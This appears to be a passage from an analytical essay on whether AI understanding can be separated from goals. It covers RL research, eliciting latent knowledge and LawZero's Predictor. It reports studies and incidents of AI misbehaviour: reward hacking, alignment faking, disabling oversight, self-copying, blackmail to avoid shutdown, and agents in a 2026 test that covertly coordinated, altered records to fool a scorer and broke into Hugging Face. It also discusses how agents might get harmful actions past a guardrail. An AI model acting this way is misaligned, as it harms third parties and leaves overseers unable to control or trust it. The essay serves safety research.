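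Three small models learned to do each operation almost perfectly but were not trained on mixed sequences. None of them solved any of 150 mixed problems in 64 attempts at each. After RL, two of them still solved none, while the third solved 48% on the first attempt. According to its training logs, the third model had occasionally solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems before RL, which explained the difference. After training on 100 worked examples of mixed sequences, one of the other two models solved 6% on the first attempt, and RL raised this to 45%. The share it solved at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64) also rose, from 18% to 48%, so RL had done more than make the model reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

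*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a similar pattern in algebra, where RL enabled a model to solve problems with three to five parts, but only if it had already seen some two-part ones. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) reports that RL-trained models playing Countdown, a game about combining given numbers to reach a target, could build expressions with structures they had not seen in training. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that RL adds real ability when the tasks are slightly harder than anything in pretraining, but not when they are much harder.

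These findings are consistent with RL extending a model's abilities only one step at a time, where each ability it makes reliable can bring a harder problem within reach. Byrnes's argument requires this progress to continue past everything people have written down, and experiments with digit strings can't show how far it goes. Nearly all of these studies use small models and brief training by the standards of the leading companies. Yue and colleagues left open whether models trained with RL on a larger scale would overtake their base models.

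### The four per cent

The most informative comparison concerns where in an answer the gain from RL arises. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used 120 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. RL had raised a small model's pass@1 on these problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers ran the base model and the RL-trained model side by side on the same half-written answer. Where the models' choices of next token differed, the researchers used the RL-trained model's choice, and the base model wrote the rest.

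The base model and the RL-trained model disagreed at only about 4% of positions. Using the RL-trained model's tokens at those positions raised the base model's score to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model start with "Alright", as the RL-trained model always did, recovered 35% of the gain by itself. Fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" didn't reproduce the rest. With 256 attempts, the combination of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the RL-trained model alone.

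The base model could evidently carry out most of the steps, and RL had taught the trained copy which step to take at certain points. This is close to what Byrnes means by learning to choose one's thoughts. Each token borrowed from the trained copy affects everything the base model writes afterwards, so the 4% figure doesn't measure how much of the understanding RL supplied.

On hard problems, the useful choices don't seem to be just those the base model already rates as likely. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) had suggested that the base model was already capable of these choices and merely failed to make them. It describes a way to spend more computation at run time to favour answers that the base model rates as likely as a whole, and reports results on a par with RL. When Zhang and colleagues tried this method, it raised scores by two to four points on an easier test but gave no consistent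 improvement on the competition problems, although they limited the length of the answers.

Studies of the networks' internals disagree in much the same way. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RL changes a model's outputs without reshaping how it represents errors in arithmetic reasoning. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 reasoning-related internal features that were insignificant early in RL but significant at the end.

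On balance, a model trained only to predict is capable of much more than its first answer shows, but RL can add judgement about what to try next and the ability to combine known steps. That counts against the claim that predicting text is enough for understanding. It doesn't show that understanding requires goals in the world, because these models were rewarded for correct answers to fixed questions, and an answer's effect on its reader couldn't change the score. This kind of RL can still teach a model to cheat the checker, but the knowledge it adds comes from rewarding correct answers.

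### Mathematics beyond the human record

AI systems have come closest to superhuman understanding in mathematics, where a machine can check a proof that no person has seen before. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is a useful example because its training is public. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, AlphaProof combines a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's reinforcement learning method. After learning briefly from human proofs, it generated more than 100 million further proof steps by itself and outperformed systems trained only on human data.

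AlphaProof also searched heavily at run time. DeepMind reported that at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof needed up to three days for some problems, while human contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. During that time it kept training on variations of the problem it was trying to solve. This supports Byrnes and Sutton, since the system improved by trying things that nobody had written down. It also supports Yudkowsky's exception for formal proofs, because the proof checker rewarded only valid proofs.

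In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They include a result about where the Riemann zeta function has no zeros and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

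Anyone can rerun a Lean check, so a reader doesn't have to trust the model or the company about whether the steps follow. But the check doesn't show that the formal statement means what the manuscript's title claims, or that the result is new. Mathematicians have to judge both, though reading a statement is usually much quicker than checking a long proof.

A valid proof doesn't show how the model found it. Seven hundred proofs could come from a thousand attempts by a model with excellent judgement or a million attempts by one with poor judgement, and the results would look the same because the checker discards the failures. To find out what RL contributed, researchers would have to give the base model the same number of attempts, as Yue and colleagues did with much easier problems.

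In 2025 there was still evidence that RL couldn't find new methods. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that RL greatly improved models on familiar types of mathematics problem, but that accuracy stayed near zero in most settings that required a new strategy. AlphaProof's results had already cast doubt on whether this was a limit of RL itself, rather than of the models and amounts of training researchers had tried.

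### What watching can't reveal

A mathematician can learn whether a proof is valid by reading it. Causes are harder to learn about, as the critic of Bengio's 2025 proposal pointed out.

Suppose two switches, X and Y, are each on half the time and agree 90% of the time. Both are on in 45% of observations, both are off in 45%, and each of the two mixed cases makes up 5%. X might cause Y, with Y copying X nine times in ten, or Y might cause X in the same way. Both explanations predict the same percentages, so more observations of this kind wouldn't show which is right.

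The explanations differ about what happens if someone sets X by hand:

- If X causes Y, turning X on makes Y come on with probability 0.9.
- If Y causes X, turning X on does nothing to Y, which is on with probability 0.5.

A few trials are enough to tell the difference. Each time Y comes on, the odds that X causes Y rise by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each time Y stays off, they fall by a factor of five. If Y comes on in nine of ten trials, the odds are about 40 to 1.

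This limits prediction from passive data. But as with the medical studies in LawZero's data, the system can learn from trials that other people ran if the record shows that they set X themselves, and human writing contains many such records.

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues trained agents only to imitate an expert who first experimented to discover which variables affected which, then used the result to reach a goal. When the agents could act for themselves, they experimented too, and found causal links that had never appeared in their training data. A system can therefore learn from records how to experiment, as well as what past experiments found. But the agents still had to run new experiments to find these links. Because the expert they imitated was pursuing a goal, the study doesn't show that a system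 can learn such skills without also learning to pursue goals.

### A world model first and a planner afterwards

V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, comes close to the separation that LawZero hopes for, in a much simpler domain. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025) trained it in two stages, neither of which involved rewards. They first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video to predict an abstract description of the hidden parts of a clip, instead of every pixel. They then trained a second predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of robot arms, which included the arms' movements, so it could learn what each movement leads to.

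The researchers added planning only afterwards. A user gives the robot a picture of the desired result, such as a cup in a new place. A program proposes many short sequences of movements, uses the model to predict the result of each, and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the picture. The robot makes the first movement, and the program plans again. Robot arms picked up and moved objects this way in two laboratories that had supplied no training data.

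The same world model would work with any picture, or with no planner at all. It also illustrates the two switches. Video of people moving cups shows what tends to happen, but the researchers needed recordings of robot arms to teach the model what a given command to the arm would do. There were less than a ten-thousandth as many hours of these recordings as of video. People operated the arms, so the model learned from interventions it hadn't chosen.

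Chu and colleagues, like Gwern, see an advantage in letting an agent gather its own data. A robot that keeps dropping wet cups will collect a lot of data about wet cups, while recordings of competent work may contain none. Chu and colleagues also reserve the highest of their three levels of world modelling for systems that gather new evidence and revise their own model when its predictions fail. A person could gather the data for a system like V-JEPA 2, but only after noticing that wet cups were the problem. V-JEPA 2 shows that the separation is possible, but moving cups is far from superhuman understanding, so it doesn't show that the separation works for new science.

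### Why laboratories are harder than proofs

In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that success in mathematics won't carry over easily to the natural sciences. They accept that current systems are useful partners for human scientists, but object to the claim that language models with tools, memory and critics can run the whole research process alone, from choosing a problem to interpreting the results.

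Part of their case is that published papers report conclusions that worked out, but seldom mention that a reagent behaves differently depending on the supplier, or that several groups tried a promising material and gave up. A model trained on these papers doesn't learn when to abandon an idea. Bisht and colleagues cite a study in which language models in simulated research could extend known results but consistently missed anomalies that should have made them drop a hypothesis.

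They also worry that training on human preferences pushes models towards consensus. In their own experiment, 12 leading models from four providers tended to propose similar hypotheses in two natural sciences. That would be a problem for a system meant to find what people have missed. Unlike RL on checkable answers, RL on human preferences rewards answers that people like, so a model that earns more reward could discover less.

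None of this shows that discovery requires a machine with goals. One of their examples suggests that it doesn't. In 2016 chemists trained a program on their unpublished failed attempts to make certain crystals. The program then chose conditions for making new crystals of this kind more successfully than experienced chemists did. It was a predictor that had learned from a fixed set of records, and its success depended on having better records than the published ones.

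Time is a harder obstacle, especially for training by reward. A proof checker can respond within seconds, while making a new battery material can take months, and someone then has to interpret the result. Suppose a system needs 256 attempts for its first success. That takes about 43 minutes at ten seconds per attempt, but 64 years at three months per attempt, unless many laboratories work in parallel. Bisht and colleagues therefore recommend training systems on scientific simulations. These are faster, but a standard simulation of a material's stability still takes hours and gives only an approximate answer, and a system rewarded for doing well in it will also learn to exploit the simulation's errors.

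## Where harmful behaviour in AI systems has come from

In December 2025, researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba reported that one of their AI agents had opened a connection to an outside computer and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* cites the case as an example of *implicit agency*, goal-directed behaviour that the designers didn't specify. But an agent might do this for at least three reasons. Training may have reinforced whatever behaviour raised its score, the model may have learned from human writing to act like someone who wants things, or it may have made a mistake.

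These explanations predict different things. Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a program, and the agent deletes a test that the program fails. If reward is the cause, agents will mostly delete tests when they can't fix the program, and will do so more often as they train on tasks that reward passing. If imitation is the cause, a base model should also delete tests when prompted to act like a careless programmer, and agents should do other humanlike things that don't raise any score, such as resisting shutdown. If incoherence is the cause, the agent will delete a test on one attempt and break something unrelated on the next, and running it again will often fix the problem.

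Harmful behaviour comes from selection by outcomes only in the reward explanation, and that selection happens during training. The trained model may or may not also compare outcomes when it runs. If the imitation explanation is right, there is less reason to hope that training on text alone keeps a model from having goals. If most failures are incoherent, overseers have less reason to fear a hidden search, but they still have to prevent accidents.

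### Cheating that earned a reward

The best test of the reward explanation is to change how a model is rewarded while keeping the task the same. Farquhar and colleagues did this in their loan experiment, where the model hid applicants' nationality only when training credited its descriptions with later rewards. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), traces such behaviour to the gap between what designers want and the simplified measure that training rewards. It argues that reward hacking is no longer just a set of isolated bugs, because large models can reason about how people evaluate them.

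OpenAI has published evidence from much larger training runs. After its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, OpenAI searched past training records for similar behaviour. Its technical report describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but got access to the original, copied it and earned a reward. Another agent had to set a particular time on a social media post, but the page it was using did not allow that. It took control of more of the machine than anyone intended, changed the time and also earned a reward.

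Cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the model behind most of the break-in. In at least one of those runs, probing of the surrounding systems also became more common. Most of the cheating was finding answers on public websites or in earlier versions of the code. OpenAI admits that cheating is hard to distinguish from acceptable shortcuts, because people often want an agent to find shortcuts.

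Tasks that can't be solved honestly are especially bad for training. In RL that compares answers within a group, the model learns nothing when every answer is an honest failure, so training on such a task can only reinforce successful cheating. OpenAI reports that faulty tasks got into its training and that models probed their surroundings most when the expected tools didn't work, though it doesn't say that it uses exactly this kind of RL.

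The models also became more capable during these runs, so some of the increase may come from a better ability to cheat rather than a stronger tendency to try. OpenAI made these measurements itself, after it knew what to look for. Even so, in the individual cases, training rewarded behaviour that the designers didn't want.

### Copying people who want things

LawZero thinks implicit agency begins before any RL. A model trained to predict human text learns how people pursue goals, including bad ones, and that people generally don't want to die. RL then makes the model behave more like a consistent agent. LawZero cites a 2024 paper by Margaret Li and colleagues, which describes a trade-off between predicting the whole range of human text and pursuing goals coherently.

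LawZero supports this account with three experiments on models from leading companies:

- Claude 3 Opus, which its developers had trained to be harmless, sometimes answered harmful requests when it believed that refusing would have consequences it wanted to avoid. Its written reasoning showed that it was complying for that reason.
- Several models that had to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled oversight or tried to copy themselves elsewhere when something stood in their way.
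- Models in charge of a fictional company's email resorted to blackmail when someone threatened to shut them down.

All these models had been through text prediction and further training, so we can't tell from the experiments which stage was responsible. Blackmail may come from stories in which threatened characters resort to it, or from training that rewards getting past obstacles. A researcher could run the same experiments on a base model and on its RL-trained copy. If the base model blackmailed people as often as the copy did, imitation would be enough to explain the behaviour. But base models are poor at following instructions, so a low rate could just mean that the model didn't understand its situation.

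In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported better evidence that imitation can produce harmful behaviour. They found that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated tasks, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. This kind of training teaches the model to imitate the examples and doesn't reward it for achieving any outcome.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, on risky financial advice raised the share of its answers that counted as misaligned from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then shifted its activations along a direction that represented honesty in the original model. Depending on the method, this raised the honesty score to 74.6% or 79.4%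 and lowered the misaligned share to 20.8% or 24.2%. The training had evidently not erased the model's representation of honesty, but restoring honest answers removed only about half of the misalignment.

One explanation is that the model infers what kind of author would write such advice and then answers everything as that author would. Suppose 1% of authors are reckless about everything and recommend a risky investment nine times in ten, while other authors do so one time in ten. One risky recommendation raises the chance that the author is reckless from 1% to 8%, and three raise it to 88%. A model that infers a reckless author would then give reckless medical advice too. The model could instead have learned to be reckless only about money, which fits the examples equally well.

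It seems hard to train a model on bad examples without making it behave worse elsewhere. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several training schedules for one set of bad examples. They found no strong case in which the model learned the examples equally well but behaved better elsewhere. This modestly supports Yudkowsky's expectation that training finds general patterns before narrow ones. They could also partly predict, from the model's activations before the narrow training, which questions it would answer badly afterwards. The pattern of bad answers therefore comes partly from what the model had learned earlier, as the imitation explanation predicts.

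Emergent misalignment counts against the claim that harmful behaviour always comes from searching for outcomes, because a model can give very harmful advice just by writing as a reckless person would. LawZero's Predictor could have the same problem, since it would also learn from human text. LawZero hopes to avoid this by training the Predictor on who said what, rather than training it to imitate them.

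### Failures without a direction

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask how much of a model's error is consistent and how much is random. They split the error on a task into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and *variance* is how much its results differ from each other. *Incoherence* here means variance divided by total error.

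Suppose a delivery robot should stop at a door but always stops three metres past it. Its squared error is 9, all of it bias, so its incoherence is 0. A robot that stops three metres short half the time and three metres past the other half also has an average squared error of 9, but its average position is at the door, so the error is all variance and its incoherence is 1. If a robot stops one metre past the door half the time and five metres past it the other half, its squared bias is 9 and its variance is 4, so its incoherence is 4/13, or about 0.31.

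They tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on scientific and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The more a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more its errors came from variance. Harder questions tend to involve longer reasoning, so they also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than usual were markedly more incoherent, though about equally accurate.

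Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the transformers got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

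Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They suggest a theoretical reason, which is that only a tiny share of the ways a system could behave amount to optimising one fixed objective, so a system won't do so without considerable effort. This rarity matters only if training doesn't select for optimisers. Training finds networks that play good chess, for example, even though they are a tiny share of possible networks.

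RobertM's post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the definition of incoherence is a poor measure of danger. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost entirely incoherent although it hardly ever makes a mistake, while a rock would count as perfectly coherent. The post adds that the paper more or less assumes that models don't deliberately deceive their testers. In a reply, someone who appears to be one of the paper's authors agrees that some of the writing overstates what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments aren't enough to establish the paper's conclusion.

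A goal-directed system can also vary widely in how it reaches its goal. Yudkowsky's blender would look very consistent if measured by the apples it blended, but very inconsistent if measured by its movements. Hägele and colleagues mostly measured results, such as which tests a program passed. Open-ended safety questions had no agreed result, so for those they measured how much the answers differed from each other, which doesn't show whether the answers served one aim.

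The most important limit, which the paper acknowledges, is that its tasks measured something close to what people wanted, so a model had little to gain by pursuing the wrong target. The paper raises the concern that when training rewards the wrong thing, consistent error will come to dominate as models improve. Its results are therefore good evidence that models often fail at random on hard questions, but weak evidence about what happens when cheating is rewarded.

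### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test whether its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone, without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents gained access to parts of its internal systems and to private data before the company shut them out.

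Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' written reasoning. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do.

Many of the tasks were impossible. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. The reward explanation predicts this, because agents that can pass honestly have less reason to cheat.

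Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers needed to pass the test. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and concluded that a second model would read the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't found the answer in the intended way. METR understands that OpenAI never ran this check. The agents could have got full marks by handing in the answers. Instead, they spent days trying to find out how the scoring worked and how to fool it, and they attacked Hugging Face largely because they hoped to find clues there.

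METR had AI programs classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these agents, 97 cited information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 cited solutions or records of other agents' work. The scorer was the main reason for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. METR didn't have time to check the classifications in detail, and the programs ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation.

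The agents generally knew they were outside the limits of their task. One wrote that the attack was out of scope, but continued because its task was impossible and other agents were doing it. Another refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a researcher under false pretences. Such concerns rarely changed what agents did, and METR found no agent that tried to alert a human. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was fairly cautiously finding out what it could do.

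### What the three explanations make of it

The agents' deceptions fit the reward explanation particularly well. The agents worked hard to alter the record of their actions, and where they gave a reason, it was to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. Yet they seemed to make little effort to alter the record of their reasoning, which a scorer with the full transcript could also have read. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries not to train on that reasoning, so the agents may have learned to leave it alone.

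Other behaviour is harder to explain by each agent's own score. Agents that found the message board were often jubilant ("We've found other agents!"), and some ruined their own chances in experiments that could only help the others. People who stumble on allies in a hopeless situation do similar things, so imitation could explain some of this. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it thinks they generalised from that to channels nobody had approved. In one training run, serious cases of unauthorised communication rose sharply, which suggests that reward played a part in the solidarity too.

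The agents were often incoherent as well. They crashed their own machines, saw patterns in random events, and quarrelled over who was in charge. One gave the others about forty seconds to object to its plan and took their silence as consent. But their errors didn't cancel out, since more than 90% of 533 agents already using the board joined the attack. They shared a false belief about the scorer and could read each other's messages. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging many separate answers from a model reduces random error. Averaging can't correct a mistake that all the answers share.

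OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they could reason. *The Hot Mess of AI* found that longer reasoning made failures more random, whereas it gave OpenAI's agents more time to find the same forbidden workaround. The two findings are compatible, because an agent that rarely gives up on an impossible task will try many things, only some of which work.

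Some agents clearly compared the consequences of their options, at least in their written reasoning. One was preparing an experiment on the scorer that might have ruined its own task. It estimated the risk of failure at more than 10% and perhaps above 20%, decided that the trick could help in fewer than 5% of cases, and cancelled the experiment. This counts as planning by the definition used here. The written reasoning may not reflect everything the network computes, but it shows that the agents weren't only repeating stored responses.

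### A search for knowledge that did harm

The ExploitGym agents' behaviour seems to support Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that good prediction requires steering. The agents were trying to understand a scoring program, and they broke into Hugging Face to find out more about it. Nobody had given them the goal of harming the company.

But they valued this knowledge because they expected the scorer to judge them. If they had been told exactly how the scorer worked, most of them would have lost their main reason for the attack and would probably have handed in the answers they already had. A mathematician who wants to know whether a conjecture is true has no such use for the result. The incident shows that a search for knowledge can be dangerous when the knowledge serves some further goal and the searcher can act to get it, but not that wanting to know is dangerous by itself.

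OpenAI describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks, but the actions were much better aligned with getting a passing score, as the agents understood the scoring. LawZero's consequence-invariant training is meant to prevent this sort of pressure, and its Predictor couldn't look anything up by itself. A scaffold that gathered evidence for the Predictor could still behave as these agents did if its designers rewarded it for good results without limiting how it got them.

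### Agents and systems that only answer

A system that only returns a probability can't break into a company, so the fact that it never has isn't evidence of what it would do with tools. Systems that only answer questions can still behave badly. The model trained on risky financial advice produced harmful text, but someone would have had to follow its advice to lose money.

The length of the task also distorts the comparison. Suppose two systems each overstep their limits in one of every 10,000 decisions on average. An agent that makes 5,000 decisions in a run has a 39% chance of doing so at least once, while a system that makes one decision and stops has a 0.01% chance. Comparing the share of runs with an incident would make the agent look almost 4,000 times as dangerous, although the only difference is how long each system worked.

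The setting matters at least as much. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked systems outside its task during ExploitGym tests. The rate could fall by more than 99% when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's public products. Comparing a research agent with its safeguards switched off to a public question-answering product would therefore mostly measure the safeguards. The size of the drop also suggests that the model didn't pursue one goal regardless of circumstances, though the tests can't rule out rarer situations in which it would.

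For a fair comparison, researchers would give a base model and its RL-trained copy the same tools, impossible tasks and time, then test both again without tools. If only the trained copy cheated, reward would be the most likely source. If both did, the cheating probably came from human text. Researchers would also have to allow for the base model's lower competence, which might itself prevent it from cheating.

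The closest available evidence for what caused the Hugging Face attack is OpenAI's finding that cheating and probing rose as training went on. This makes reward the best-supported explanation, but METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to examine whether such behaviour can be traced to particular RL runs, which METR says could take weeks or months.

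## Whether separating understanding from goals would ease oversight

METR's investigators could follow the attack on Hugging Face because the agents wrote their reasoning in English and because a break-in is easy to recognise. Overseers of more capable systems may have neither advantage. If a system proposes a drug for reasons that no chemist can follow, no one will be able to tell from the proposal whether the drug is safe. The overseers would want to ask the system what it expects to happen and be able to rely on the answer.

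### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) called the problem of getting such answers ELK, after the title of their paper, *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Their standard example is a diamond in a vault full of cameras, doors and traps. As *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* recaps it, engineers train a predictor that predicts what the cameras will show next from the video and a plan for the vault's machinery. A planner then searches for a plan whose predicted video still shows the diamond.

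Suppose the planner considers a million plans. A thousand of them lock the vault well, and each gives a 99% chance that the diamond will appear on camera in the morning. Ten others put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. These give a 99.9% chance, because the picture stays up whatever a thief does, so the planner picks one of them. The predictor is right about what the camera will show. It probably represents the picture internally, since it predicts the video so well, but its output only describes the video. This is *latent knowledge*, something a model represents internally but doesn't report. More cameras would make the trick harder but wouldn't rule it out, since a plan could fool all of them or swap the diamond for a fake.

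The engineers could train another component to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?", and grade its answers in cases where they know the truth. But this could produce either a *direct translator*, which reports what the predictor represents about the diamond, or a *human simulator*, which reports what a person would conclude from the video. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares a world where the diamond is safe with one where a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. The images are identical, so the human simulator gives the same answer in both. If people label 10,000 training cases correctly, both components score 10,000, so the score doesn't favour the translator.

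Nobody can simply look up the right answer inside the predictor, because it may not use the same concepts as people. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The predictor might track the vault using concepts people have no words for, with no part of its model clearly representing the diamond.

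Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned this into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it matches the world and honest if it matches the system's own best guess. In one of their examples, a system is trained on an engineer's verdicts to judge whether computer code is correct. Even if every verdict is right, the system may learn either to recognise correct code or to predict what the engineer would say. The difference shows only on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. The paper proves that if training doesn't distinguish between systems that do equally well on the training cases, it may produce the one that simulates the evaluator.

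The theorem rules out certainty, but it doesn't establish how likely a simulator is. Engineers could also try to break the tie, for instance by penalising computation. Simulating a person takes computation, so the penalty might favour the translator, unless translating takes even more.

Graders who make mistakes are a bigger problem. If an engineer always misses one kind of bug, and 2% of the training examples contain it, an honest system that spots the bug scores 98% while a simulator of the engineer scores 100%. Friedl and colleagues prove that when graders' mistakes follow a pattern a system can learn, every system that gets the highest possible training score is a simulator.

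None of this requires the system to have goals. The vault's predictor has none, and Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI. Removing a system's goals doesn't by itself get its knowledge to the people who need it.

### Errors that nobody aims

Separating understanding from goals would change the kind of errors overseers have to catch. Suppose an overseer receives 10,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and she can check only 2,000. If the errors are spread without regard to what she can check, she will find about 20 and can estimate how many remain. If the system were trying to get false answers past her, it would put all 100 among the 8,000 she can't check, and she would find none.

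A human simulator would also do perfectly in her audit. It makes mistakes where people can't see the truth, even though it has no goal of hiding anything. So she can't assume that a system without goals makes its mistakes at random.

But she can test it in ways that wouldn't work on an opponent. Researchers could stage a theft with a picture in front of the camera, and give the system only the evidence an ordinary grader would have relied on. A human simulator would say that the diamond is safe, which would expose it. A system with the goal of passing inspections might recognise the staging and answer correctly during the test. But the test covers only deceptions that people can think of and stage. If the researchers then train on the staged thefts, they may just get a simulator of better-informed people.

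*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to use this tendency instead of suppressing it. Trainers tell a language model how good each evaluator is, then, in deployment, ask it to answer for an ideal evaluator. This relies on the model correctly extending the pattern to an evaluator better than any in its training. That is hard to check because overseers can't reliably judge the answers themselves, which is also why they need the method.

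### Trusting only the confident answers

In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio says he thinks people can be safe without solving ELK in full. He treats his Predictor as sorting statements into true, false and unknown. He argues that with enough data and computing power, the worst it can do is fail to report something it has learned, so people can trust it when it confidently calls a statement true or false.

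It is rarely certain whether an action will cause harm, so he asks instead whether the probability of harm is low enough. Chance may decide whether a drug injures someone, but a system with enough computing power could determine whether the evidence puts the probability of injury below 1%. The action goes ahead if the Predictor confirms that the risk is low enough, but not if it can't determine the answer.

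That asks much less of a system than reporting everything it knows, and an overseer can tolerate some unnecessary refusals. The number of these depends on how the Predictor generalises. In Bengio's worst case, it reports only what people would say can be deduced. Suppose 990 of 1,000 proposed experiments are harmless, but people could have established this for only 200. If the Predictor confirmed only those 200 as harmless, it would block the other 790, including any that it knew were harmless but people could not have shown to be. People might be safe without a full solution to ELK, but they would need to get closer to one to benefit from superhuman understanding.

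In the vault example, even the safety half of the argument is doubtful. Bengio's worst case is harmless only if people are right about what they can deduce. That is true of a proof, but people who watched the vault's video would confidently and wrongly deduce that the diamond is there. A Predictor that had learned to report what people would conclude would make the same confident mistake. To avoid it, the Predictor must interpret "the diamond is in the vault" as a claim about the diamond, not about people's conclusions.

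When an audience member asked what might prove hard, Bengio named this problem. He has arguments that the meaning of such statements shouldn't drift, but he can't completely rule it out. He suggests testing whether the Predictor uses the statements as a normal language model would. That test should catch crude changes of meaning, but a language model trained on human text may also describe the picture as a diamond, so the test is a poor check in the cases that matter most here.

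Bengio and colleagues give a better reply in their July paper. The Explainer has to put its hypotheses into sentences, and training favours hypotheses that help account for the data. "Someone put a picture in front of the camera" would help to explain why the diamond on the screen never catches the light, so training encourages the system to consider that sentence before anyone asks. Nothing similar encouraged the component that the vault's engineers added afterwards to consider it. Bengio and colleagues concede that the Predictor may also contain knowledge that it never expresses in words.

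### Vetting an agent's actions

LawZero plans to use the Predictor first to check agents' proposed actions. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of an agent that wants to install a patch for a software weakness. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the weakness, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness. Ordinary code compares these estimates with limits that people have set, and can then allow the patch, send the plan back for revision, refer the decision to a person or fall back on a safer option.

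A company could use a second agent as the monitor instead, but that agent might have its own reasons to let harmful actions through. Lu and Bengio cite AIs that broke safety rules to protect other AIs, and METR found no agent that tried to alert a human to the Hugging Face attack. A Predictor trained as LawZero intends would gain nothing from judging an action safe or harmful.

The Predictor's errors aren't deliberate, but an agent whose proposals it screens may still gain a lot from them by submitting proposals until one passes. Suppose the Predictor wrongly clears one harmful proposal in 1,000, and its errors are independent. An agent that submits 1,000 different harmful proposals then has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and after 5,000 the chance is over 99%.

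The agent needn't intend any harm or know how the Predictor works. The agents in OpenAI's ExploitGym tests kept looking for workarounds because they couldn't solve their tasks honestly, and a strict guardrail could put an agent in a similar position. Training can make this worse if engineers keep the versions of an agent that get the most done with the guardrail in place, because this selects for behavior that gets past it. The finished agent may then need very few attempts to do so.

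The same pressure applies to the definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues write that a definition able to withstand optimisation would arguably already solve the alignment problem. They add that theirs needn't be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis. That is reasonable while the guardrail checks a Predictor that isn't searching for loopholes. But once the guardrail checks an agent's plans, the agent may well find harmful actions that the definition doesn't cover.

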